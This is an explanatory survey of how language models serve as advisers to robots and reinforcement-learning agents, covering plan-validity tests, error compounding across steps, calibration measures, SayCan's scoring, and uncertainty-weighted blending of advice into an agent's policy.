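# Language models as advisers to robots and other agents that act step by step: how reliable their guidance is

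## How a language model can advise an agent that acts step by step

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. That text includes recipes, manuals and descriptions of ordinary chores, so an LLM can usually list the steps for making breakfast or clearing up a spilled drink. Since about 2022, researchers have used this ability to advise robots, game-playing programs and other software agents. The LLM proposes a single action, an intermediate goal (a subgoal) or a complete plan, and the agent acts on it.

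This kind of advice is harder to judge than a quiz answer, which is right or wrong on its own, because each action changes the robot's surroundings and so changes the starting point for every later action.

### A task made of steps

Suppose someone asks a household robot for a glass of milk. The robot has to go to the kitchen, open the fridge, take out the milk, set it on the counter, close the fridge, open a cupboard, take out a glass, set it beside the milk, pour, and carry the glass to the table. The order of these ten actions matters, since the robot has to open the fridge before it can take out the milk.

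A state is one arrangement of the robot and its surroundings, such as "fridge closed, milk inside, hand empty". An action moves the robot from one state to another, though not always the intended one, since a carton can slip. A reward is a number that scores what happened. The simplest scheme gives 1 if the milk reaches the table and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start to success, failure or a limit on the number of steps. A sequential task is any task with this structure, where each action changes the state in which the agent must choose its next action.

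In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns a policy by trial and error. It tries actions, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more. This can be very slow. If the only reward comes after ten correct actions in a row, an agent that starts by acting at random may need a great many episodes to earn anything. People can speed up learning by showing the agent what to do, but their time is expensive, which is one reason researchers turned to language models.

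### Four roles for the adviser

Most obviously, a language model can write the whole plan before the agent acts. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, gave the language models GPT-3 and Codex one example of a chore with its steps, then named a new chore and asked for its steps. The chores were set in VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 basic actions. The plans read well, but the simulator could carry out only 18% of them. Some used phrases that matched no permitted action, such as "microwave the chocolate milk", and a plan also fails if it leaves out a step that people take for granted, like opening the fridge. Huang and colleagues raised the share the simulator could run to 79%, mainly by replacing each step with the closest permitted action before the model wrote the next one. Human judges rated the resulting plans somewhat less correct, so part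 of the gain came from plans that the simulator could run but that did not do the chore.

An adviser can also help while another program is still learning. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, used BERT, a small language model, to recommend actions in a grid world where an agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. They ran each prompt through the model several times, with a random tenth of its units switched off, and averaged the results. The system then blends the adviser's probabilities with the agent's own:

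P(action) = (1 − H) × P(adviser) + H × P(agent)

H is the entropy of the recommendation, which measures how evenly the adviser spreads its probability over the available actions. Suppose H is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adviser gives "pick up the key" a probability of 0.9, and the agent gives it 0.3. The blend is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, which is closer to the adviser's probability than to the agent's. With an H of 0.8, the agent's own policy would dominate. This weighting protects the agent from uncertain advice but not from advice that is confident and wrong, because H is then small and the bad action receives almost full weight.

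A language model can also review another controller's proposals, accepting, changing or rejecting each movement before the robot makes it. Or it can command the robot directly, for instance by giving target positions for the gripper. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers both uses with a current general-purpose model from OpenAI, along with a version in which the model only sets subgoals and a separate controller pursues them. That last version is open loop, meaning that the robot receives the advice once and carries it out without review. In a closed loop, the adviser sees the results and can revise its advice.

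### What the adviser has learned beforehand

Language models in the same advisory role can differ greatly in their exposure to the task. In zero-shot use, the model has had no training on the task and receives no worked examples of it. In in-context learning, the model's input contains examples or notes, but its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, do not change. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on data or rewards from the task.

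Researchers do not always use terms such as "zero-shot" in the same way. Huang and colleagues used it in their title, but their prompts included a worked example of another chore, which many researchers would now count as in-context learning. A model can also be given notes far longer than one example. In the study of GPT-6-Astra, the model worked through training demonstrations and wrote a package of instructions, reference movements and helper code, which it consulted in every test episode. Although its weights never changed, it would be misleading to describe such a system as untrained for the task.

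Fine-tuning on robot data produces a different kind of system, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in 2023. Its predecessor, PaLM-E, produced English commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and a smaller model on the robot translated them into motion. The RT-2 team removed the smaller model. RT-2 received an instruction and a picture and returned a string of numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, often dozens of times for one task. To train the model, workers steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 task attempts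 over 17 months.

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison fine-tuned their adviser too, on the choices of an oracle, a program that gives the correct action. On the larger of their two grids, the fine-tuned adviser matched the oracle's choice 90% of the time.

### Why an adviser that is usually right can still fail

If the steps are independent and any error makes the task fail, an adviser that is right with probability p at each step guides the agent through t steps with probability pᵗ. An adviser that is right 90% of the time therefore gets the agent through the ten steps of the milk errand with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. One that is right 99% of the time succeeds on about 90% of such errands, but on only 37% of hundred-step tasks.

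Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length H at which success drops to a chosen rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up

If the chance s of getting every step right is set at one half, an adviser that is right 90% of the time can guide a task of about 7 steps, and one that is right 99% of the time can guide a task of about 69. Small gains in accuracy near 100% therefore allow much longer tasks.

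Catching errors also helps, even if the adviser itself doesn't improve. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the wrong steps, and the adviser gets one retry that is also right 90% of the time. The success rate per step rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972, and the errand now succeeds 75% of the time.

| Success per step | Ten steps | A hundred steps | Steps until success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
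| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 97.2% (90% with checking and one retry) | 75% | 6% | 25 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |

These figures assume that every step is equally hard, errors at different steps are independent, an uncaught error ruins the task, a caught error does no damage, and a retry is independent of earlier attempts and has the same chance of success. Real systems depart from all of these assumptions, in some cases in the adviser's favour but in most cases not.

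The retry is the weakest point, because a program that always picks its most probable output will repeat the same wrong action if it is given the same prompt. Leaving the failure in the prompt does not reliably prevent this. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on simulated tool use and program repair. Once the transcript recorded a failed call and its error message, the models became more likely to write the same call again. Its probability among four candidate actions rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the text of the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of this effect. These models are tiny by current standards, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for the best ones. But dependence between attempts is not limited to small models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026)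 examined repeated runs of 26 AI systems on software tasks. In 83% of cases, all runs by one system on one task ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If the retry in the milk example were right half the time instead of 90%, the errand would succeed 54% of the time. If the retry always repeated the mistake, the success rate would go back to 35%.

The 80% assumed for the checker is also optimistic if the checker is another language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A second model may therefore approve the first model's errors.

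Some errors can't be fixed by retrying. In one simulated trial, GPT-6-Astra knocked over a cup early on, stood it up again and continued pouring. The spilled liquid stayed on the table, and the episode failed with most of its steps unused.

The assumption that a model's accuracy stays constant from step to step is also doubtful. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list pairing words with whole numbers, then asked them to keep a running total as they received one word per turn. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further. The planted errors did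 not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments comparing how accurately two open reasoning models handled the same opening steps in a short task and in one twice as long. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the drop. An adviser's score on short tasks may therefore overstate its accuracy on longer ones.

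The risk of failure may instead fall as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a constant risk for each minute the task would take a human, which implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines. Zhao shows that plotting success rates against task length cannot determine whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk at each step and half carry 20%, the average risk at the first step is 10.5%. By the eleventh step most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining tasks is about 3%, even though the risk per step within each task has not changed.

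*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors compound independently from step to step as a useful null model, not an established law. It cites agents that run a simulated vending-machine business well in most runs but fail completely in a few. That seems the right way to use the arithmetic, which shows why 90% reliability at each step is not enough but can't predict how often a particular robot will bring the milk.

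### Confidence in the advice

A checker needs a way to pick out doubtful steps, and the easiest signal to obtain is the adviser's own confidence. Its usefulness depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the advice is right, so a well-calibrated adviser is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right advice from wrong.

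Shoaeinaeini and Harrison use two standard measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin m by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The Brier score averages the squared distance between each confidence fᵢ and its outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

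Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. For example, suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations. It gives 60 of them with 90% confidence, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 of those (60%) are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, all from overconfidence in the first group. For the Brier score, each recommendation made with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and each made with 60% confidence adds 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong. The total is 22.2, which divided by 100 recommendations gives a score of 0.222.

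Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked right answer is given higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. This adviser scores 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An adviser that is also right 69 times in 100 but states 69% every time has an ECE of zero and a better Brier score, 0.214. Yet it is no use to the checker, because every step looks equally doubtful and its AUROC is 0.5. An adviser that attached 99% to all its right answers and 95% to all its wrong ones would be badly overconfident, but a checker that stopped everything below 97% would catch every mistake. A good calibration score alone is therefore weak evidence that a robot can tell when to stop and ask. One way to turn an adviser's stated confidence into a decision is conformal prediction, which uses past cases to build a set of options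 that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

Both measures also require someone to specify which action was right. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's oracle accepts only one action as correct in each state, so it counts an equally good alternative as an error.

### SayCan: useful times possible

A language model can suggest a step that would help but that the robot cannot carry out. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presents SayCan, a system designed around this problem. In the paper's example, a person tells a kitchen robot about a spilled drink. A language model may well suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which is reasonable in general but useless if the kitchen has none or the robot cannot use one.

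SayCan gives the robot a fixed list of short skills, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table", and scores each one twice. The language model supplies the probability that the skill's description is a sensible next step for the instruction. A value function supplies the probability that the skill will succeed from the current state. In RL, a value function estimates the reward an agent can expect from where it stands, and when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure (with no discount for delay), that estimate is a probability of success. SayCan multiplies the two:

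score(skill) = P(skill is useful, given the instruction) × P(skill succeeds, given the current state)

Suppose the language model gives the vacuum cleaner 0.6 and the sponge 0.3, while the value functions give them 0.1 and 0.8. Multiplying these gives the vacuum cleaner 0.06 and the sponge 0.24, so the robot chooses the sponge even though the language model rated the vacuum cleaner higher. The robot performs the chosen skill, the system adds it to the list of steps so far, and the scoring repeats until "done" scores highest. The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a real case: the language model rated "pick up the sponge" highest, but the robot had not yet found one, so the value functions changed the choice to "find a sponge".

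Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability the language model gave it. The product also doesn't correct for errors in either number. If the value function wrongly gave the vacuum cleaner 0.9, its score would be 0.54, by far the highest.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, with three people judging each result. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a valid sequence of skills for 84% of instructions and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, valid plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. A control policy given the full instruction, with no language model to break it into steps, completed none. Both the language model's advice and the value functions' check on it therefore helped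 a great deal. On long errands, 73% of plans were valid, but the robot finished only 47% of the errands. Most failures on these errands occurred because the language model ended the plan too soon, for instance after the robot had brought one of two objects.

SayCan adds each chosen skill to its list whether or not the skill worked. Its only feedback comes from the value functions, which evaluate the current state before the next choice. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high predicted chance of success.

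## Tests of written plans

The simplest way to test an adviser uses no robot. Researchers describe a starting situation and a goal, and the language model writes a complete plan. A program then checks that the rules permit each step and that the last step achieves the goal. Such a program can grade thousands of plans by the same rules.

### Plans that sounded right but would not run

In 2022, Huang and colleagues had ten people judge whether household plans would complete each chore, and checked whether the VirtualHome simulator could run the steps. The largest version of GPT-3 scored highest with the judges, who approved its plans 78% of the time, compared with 70% for plans written by humans. It scored lowest in the simulator, which could run only 8% of its plans. The simulator could run 39% of the plans from GPT-2, a much smaller model, but mostly because GPT-2 had copied the worked example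 from its prompt and ignored the chore.

The researchers' full method for fitting plans to the permitted actions raised the runnable share of GPT-3's plans from 8% to 73%. Judges' approval of GPT-3's plans fell from 78% to 66%, and their approval of Codex's plans fell by ten points. Some steps combined several actions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and no single permitted action matched them well. Other plans ended too early, partly because the simulator lacked an action that the chore needed. With only ten judges, the approval rates each have a standard error of five to eight points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

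### How a program checks a plan

Most later tests use problems for which a computer can fully check a plan. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file lists the available actions, each with its preconditions (facts that must be true before the action can happen) and effects (facts the action changes). A second file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The checker tests the first step's preconditions against the starting facts, applies the step's effects, and moves on to the next step. It rejects the plan if any precondition is false or if the goal is not met at the end.

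The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges blocks, holding one at a time. The arm can pick up a block from the table, put one down there, stack the block it is holding on another, or unstack a block from the one beneath it. It can only take a block that has nothing on top.

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, give an example with three blocks. Block c sits on block a, block b is on the table, and the goal is to have b on c. Two steps are enough: pick up b, then stack b on c. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, wrote four:

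1. Pick up c.
2. Stack c on a.
3. Stack b on c.
4. Stack a on b.

The checker rejects this plausible-looking plan at step 1 because "pick up" works only on a block that is on the table, and c is on a. Changing the first step to "unstack c from a" would not fix the plan. Step 2 would put c back where it started, and step 3 would fail because the arm never picked up b. The finished tower would also be impossible, with a on b, b on c and c on a.

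However, replacing c with b and a with c turns the first two steps into the correct plan. The model had produced the right sequence of actions for the wrong blocks. Armony and colleagues tested how often they could correct a failed plan by swapping names, shifting the order of the steps and trimming the result to match a known solution. On Logistics and three-block problems with two-step solutions, this raised the number of valid plans by 28% for models from 2025, but by only 11% for models from 2026. For six-step solutions, the gain fell from 13.5% to zero. The older models may often have reused a familiar solution without fitting it to the problem, while the newer models' failures are less often of this kind.

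Some errors in written plans are obvious. In tests that Armony and colleagues ran between June and September 2026, 58% of the invalid plans broke a precondition with their first action.

### The same problems in unfamiliar words

Blocksworld is a textbook problem, so a model's training text probably contains many examples with solutions, and a correct plan could come from recall instead of planning. PlanBench, a set of planning problems that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, addresses this with Mystery Blocksworld problems, which give the actions and facts unrelated names. For example, "stack" might become "overcome". The preconditions, the effects and the shortest solution stay the same. The renamed problem is exactly as hard as the original for a classical planner, which searches systematically through possible sequences of actions. A language model that does worse on the renamed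 problem must have been relying on the original words.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times. Each time, they replaced a larger share of the names with meaningless ones. Each problem could be solved in ten steps or fewer.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
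|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed or illegal steps. With 40 problems, the small rise at the end is little evidence of a real increase, and even the first and last figures have wide margins of error (52–80% and 26–55%).

Debnath and colleagues measured structural difficulty by the length of the shortest solution, which renaming cannot change. They also showed that an old planning formula estimates this length well without solving the problem. The formula adds up the estimated number of actions needed to reach each part of the goal, assuming that no action undoes another. Its ranking of problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking across three types of problem. But a formula based only on structure cannot predict the effect of wording. Structure also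 predicted little about Qwen's results on Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, because the model solved almost none of those problems, easy or hard.

A drop after renaming does not prove that a model was reciting stored plans, because meaningful names also make it easier for both people and models to follow which facts are true. Qwen's whole answer was also limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), which left little room to work through an unfamiliar vocabulary.

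Some newer models do equally well with familiar names and new ones. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of Logistics problems and about the same share of a renamed set. It also solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. GPT-5.4 solved 49% of Logistics problems, 7% of the renamed set and 33% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. Not all language models, therefore, depend heavily on familiar words, though Gemini's training data may have included the renamed problems, which have been public for years.

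### The dispute over whether language models can plan

In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan reliably on their own but can still help with planning. They proposed an arrangement called LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests plans and a separate program decides whether to accept them:

1. The language model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. The checker tests the plan. If every step is legal and the plan reaches the goal, the process ends.
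3. Otherwise, the checker reports what went wrong, such as "step 1: c is not on the table".
4. The system adds this report to the prompt, and the model writes another plan. The loop continues until a plan passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

The checker must be sound, meaning it never accepts an invalid plan. Any plan the loop produces is then correct, provided the PDDL files describe the situation correctly. A second language model used as the checker could not guarantee this. Even with a sound checker, the loop may not find a plan.

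*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10–12% of the puzzles on its own and about 43% with LLM-Modulo, which adds an external checker. Retrying alone could explain this large gain, so it doesn't show that the model learned from the checker's reports. Five independent attempts with an 11% chance each would include at least one success 44% of the time, and the checker would recognise it.

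Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, weakened the case against language models as planners. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, tested nine models and Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, on 93 PDDL problems. The two best models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63%, while Fast Downward solved 98% with up to ten minutes per problem.

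Results for the nine models, all now out of date, varied widely by type of problem. Both leading models solved all 20 Blocksworld problems, and Claude's solutions averaged 20 steps compared with Fast Downward's 27. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks and must keep track of which glasses are clean, the best model solved 4 of 14 problems. In Tidybot, where robots clear up a house, no model solved more than 1 of 19, while Fast Downward solved 17. Plan length alone cannot explain the differences, because Fast Downward's plans averaged about 40 steps both in Tidybot and in Satellite, where spacecraft have to photograph targets, yet two of the models solved 85% of the Satellite problems.

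La Malfa and colleagues tested newer models, alone and with a classical planner. The language model has a different job in their system than in LLM-Modulo. It translates the problem into PDDL files, which it corrects over up to four rounds, and the planner finds the plan. The table gives average success on four sets of PlanBench problems, including the two renamed ones.

| Model | Alone | With a classical planner |
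|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 92% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 75% | 90% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 98% | 98% |

For Gemini-3-flash, the planner made no difference. GPT-5.4's score of 28% is strange, because GPT-5-mini is an older and smaller model from the same company. The two may have done different amounts of reasoning before they answered, in which case the score reflects the settings more than GPT-5.4's ability. The grading was also inconsistent. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference solution, and when they graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate on a set of problems varied by about seven points on average.

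Armony and colleagues used a program to check the models' plans and got much less favourable results. Across five sets of problems, 54% of plans from Claude Opus 4.8 were valid, 52% from GPT 6 Sol and 46% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four small open models scored between 5% and 11%. These figures exclude about a third of the 16,000 attempts by the eight models tested, because the model ran out of time or gave no usable plan. Counting those attempts as failures would lower the overall success rate.

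Much of the disagreement between studies may come from how they present the problem. The three leading models tested by Armony and colleagues each scored 39% on Satellite, less than half the best scores Goebel and Zips had reported a year earlier. Goebel and Zips gave the models PDDL files, while Armony and colleagues used both PDDL and ordinary English. Averaged over all the models in the later study, 57% of Satellite plans were valid with PDDL prompts, compared with 3% to 17% for the three kinds of English prompt. The small models produced almost no valid Satellite plans, so the leading models must have scored well above 57% with PDDL.

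Reasoning models solve many problems correctly, including some with unfamiliar names, so these results do not fit the claim that language models cannot plan at all. The results also support checking the models' plans, because even when 97% are valid, the invalid ones may look just like the rest. When a PDDL description exists, checking a plan is far easier than finding one, so there is little reason to skip the check. But a classical planner can often solve the problem from such a description without any advice, so the language model may be most useful for writing the description, which otherwise takes an expert.

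### Long corridors, many constraints and pictures

Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B on Sokoban puzzles whose difficulty depends almost entirely on length. Each puzzle is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box in between, so the solution is to move in the same direction the right number of times. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long and set in four orientations, with eight attempts at each. Accuracy fell sharply when the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. The models usually chose the right direction but miscounted the squares. On long corridors they often repeated the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

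Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner helped only modestly. The model had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and it made syntax errors in 7 of 320 runs. More often, it wrote a valid file for a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle.

Other models have solved problems longer than 30 moves. La Malfa and colleagues reran the longest corridors, of 90 to 100 squares, and found that Gemini-2.5-flash solved 78%, Gemini-3-flash 76% and GPT-5 34%. If errors were independent and equally likely at every move, a 76% success rate over about 95 moves would mean an accuracy of 99.7% per move. Both Gemini models did worse with the planner, and Gemini-2.5-flash dropped to 20%. The limit Monti and colleagues found therefore applied to the models they tested. The planner results also show that translating a problem for a planner can introduce more errors than it removes.

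Everyday planning is often difficult because many requirements have to hold at once. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 467 problems such as staff rosters, travel routes and emergency responses. A language model graded each answer against a checklist. The best performer, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, met 92% of the requirements but produced a fully correct plan for only 63% of the problems. These figures are compatible, since six independent requirements, each met 92% of the time, would all hold in about 61% of plans. On problems with 15 or more requirements, the success rate fell to 40%. About two thirds of GPT-5.4's failures came from wrong calculations or assignments, and 11% from losing track of the plan's changing state. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so a current model could probably score higher than 63%.

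*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench, comes closer to robotics by using pictures. It contains 699 questions about scenes that a robot might face. Of these, 230 ask for a plan with several steps, such as an order for rearranging objects, and the rest test whether a model understands the layout of a scene or a sequence of events. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max did best of 28 models, with 75.0% overall. It scored higher on planning (82%) than on spatial questions (66%). GPT-5.6-sol scored 66% overall and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51%. The comparison does not include any GPT-6 model.

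A model's average score can again hide large differences between kinds of task. Kimi-K3, which came second overall, correctly answered 93% of the questions about planning within a capacity limit but only 10% of those about rearranging objects. A robot's owner would therefore need to know which kind of task the robot will face. The grading looks more dependable than in most tests that use a language model as judge, since the model's grades matched those of human graders on all 200 answers that Feng and colleagues sampled.

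### Perception, execution and feedback

A PDDL problem gives the model every relevant fact. A robot has to work out those facts from its sensors, and it can get them wrong. A checker would approve "take out the milk" whenever the problem file places milk in the fridge, even if someone finished the carton that morning. The pictures in Plan-Bench pose part of this difficulty, but the model only answers questions about them and cannot open a cupboard or move to get a better view.

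Tests of written plans also leave out execution. In Blocksworld, a legal action always works, but a real gripper can drop the block or knock over the tower while reaching for it. SayCan's robot failed to complete some instructions for which it had valid plans.

Tests without feedback can make an adviser look worse than it would be in use. Every step of a written plan has to be right, but an adviser in a closed loop can respond when a step fails. If Gemma's robot tried to pick up c from the table and found nothing there, the model could correct the plan before the robot did any harm. Many of the invalid plans that Armony and colleagues collected would fail at this early stage.

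Other errors would be harder to notice. In the Satellite problems, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans contained only legal steps, but just 39% reached the goal. A robot could complete every step of a legal plan without an error message and still fail to reach the goal.

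## Experiments with agents that receive the advice

Researchers measure how advice affects an agent by running the same agent on the same task with and without it and comparing the rewards. Checking a plan for errors doesn't measure this effect, since the agent might ignore a bad suggestion, recover from it, or fail the task because of it.

The results depend on the agent as well as the adviser. Advice that helps an inexperienced agent may hold back one that already does well. Chance also affects the results, because RL agents learn partly by trying random actions. Careful researchers therefore repeat each experiment with several seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. If each method is run only once, any difference between the methods' results could be due to chance.

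### Ways an agent can use advice

The agent can pick each action from a blend of the adviser's probabilities and its own. It can also receive the advice as part of its observations, for example as "adviser suggests: pick up the key", and learn from rewards when to follow it. An agent trained this way can in principle learn to ignore a poor adviser, but only after enough experience with its advice.

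An adviser can also provide demonstrations, which the agent studies before it starts acting. Or the agent can ask for advice only at some steps, which saves time and money if the adviser is a large model.

A less direct method changes what the agent learns from its actions. In RL, the "advantage" of an action is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the agent's estimates of advantage using a store of useful subgoals, which is built from the agent's own attempts and occasional output from a language model. The adjustment becomes negligible once the agent's policy is better than the advice.

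The agent receiving advice can be a learner, a robot controller whose movements a frontier model reviews, or another language model.

### Mixing advice into the policy

As early as 2024, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison pointed out that language models are often confident when they are wrong, and that an RL agent that trusts them may learn the wrong behaviour. In their grid world, the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal. It earned 0.5 each for the key and the door, and at the goal it earned 0.2 plus a bonus of up to 1 for finishing quickly. It lost 0.02 each time it tried to pick something up or open a door in the wrong place.

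Their adviser, BERT, received a text description of the grid with the positions of the agent, key, door and goal, and chose one of five actions. After fine-tuning on the oracle's choices, it matched the oracle 90% of the time on the larger grid (21,500 training states) and 93% on the smaller one (15,000).

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison estimated BERT's uncertainty by running each prompt several times with different units of the network switched off, a technique called dropout. If half the runs give "move forward" 90% and "turn left" 10%, and the other half give the reverse, each run strongly favors one action, but the average is 50% for each, so the entropy H is high. Dropout can't reveal a mistake that all the runs share, because they will all favor the same wrong action.

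The system mixes the two policies by the rule given earlier, P = (1 − H) × P(adviser) + H × P(agent). Shoaeinaeini and Harrison show two pieces of wrong advice. Without dropout, BERT told the agent to walk into a wall, with an H of only 0.23. With dropout, it told an agent in a different position to turn the wrong way, with an H of 0.67. To see how much this difference matters, suppose the adviser gives a wrong action a probability of 0.8 and the agent gives it 0.1:

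- With H = 0.23, the blend is 0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.1 = 0.64.
- With H = 0.67, the blend is 0.33 × 0.8 + 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.33.

The higher uncertainty roughly halves the chance of the wrong action. The real effect would be larger, because an uncertain adviser also gives its preferred action a lower probability. In the example with dropout, BERT gave the wrong turn a probability of 0.62, which would lower the blended probability to 0.27.

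The difference matters more because errors can repeat. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, so it receives the same advice again. With a 64% chance of the wrong action each time, it wastes an average of 1.8 moves before it tries something else, compared with 0.5 moves at a 33% chance.

However, the two mistakes came from different states, so they do not show that dropout would have raised H for the same mistake. Across all wrong advice on the larger grid, H was above 0.5 in 80% of cases with dropout and 76% without it. Even with dropout, therefore, one wrong suggestion in five received more weight than the agent's own policy. This measure also leaves out correct advice, so an adviser with an H of 0.6 for every suggestion would score 100%, although its uncertainty would not help distinguish wrong suggestions from correct ones.

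Shoaeinaeini and Harrison compared four agents on the larger grid by the area under the reward curve, which adds up the average reward over 3,040 episodes of training.

| Advice | Area under the reward curve |
|---|---|
| None | 938 |
| Weight fades steadily from 1 to 0 | 2,978 |
| Uncalibrated (no dropout) | 4,240 |
| Calibrated (dropout) | 4,319 |

Per episode, this is about 0.3 without advice and 1.4 with calibrated advice, out of a maximum of about 2.2, so advice clearly helped. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison also conclude that calibration significantly improved the advice, but calibration added only 1.8% to the area. Every run used the same seed, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

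The same caution applies to an odd result on the smaller grid, where the calibrated adviser agreed with the oracle more often but the area was slightly lower, at 4,194. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison suggest that BERT was more overconfident on this easier grid, but one run per grid isn't enough to establish this.

When the advice faded, the agent's reward fell, which suggests that the agent had not learned to do the task alone. With the uncertainty-based rule, the adviser kept its influence until the end, so the reward measures the agent and adviser together. An adviser that is right 90% of the time could produce a high reward even if the agent had learned nothing. Switching the adviser off after training would show how well the agent performs alone.

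It is also unclear why anyone would need this adviser, because the oracle already knew the best action in every state and could have guided the agent directly, without mistakes. The adviser would be more valuable if it could help with a task that the oracle could not solve.

In *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a more accurate adviser. Their oracle was A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and BERT learned to match it 99.17% of the time. They also rescaled the entropy H to lie between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, five equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.61 in natural logarithms, which would give the adviser a negative weight. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal over 1,000 training episodes.

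| Advice | 4×4 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 0% |
| Weight fades from 1 to 0 | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| Uncalibrated | 94.0% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated | 99.9% | 99.7% |

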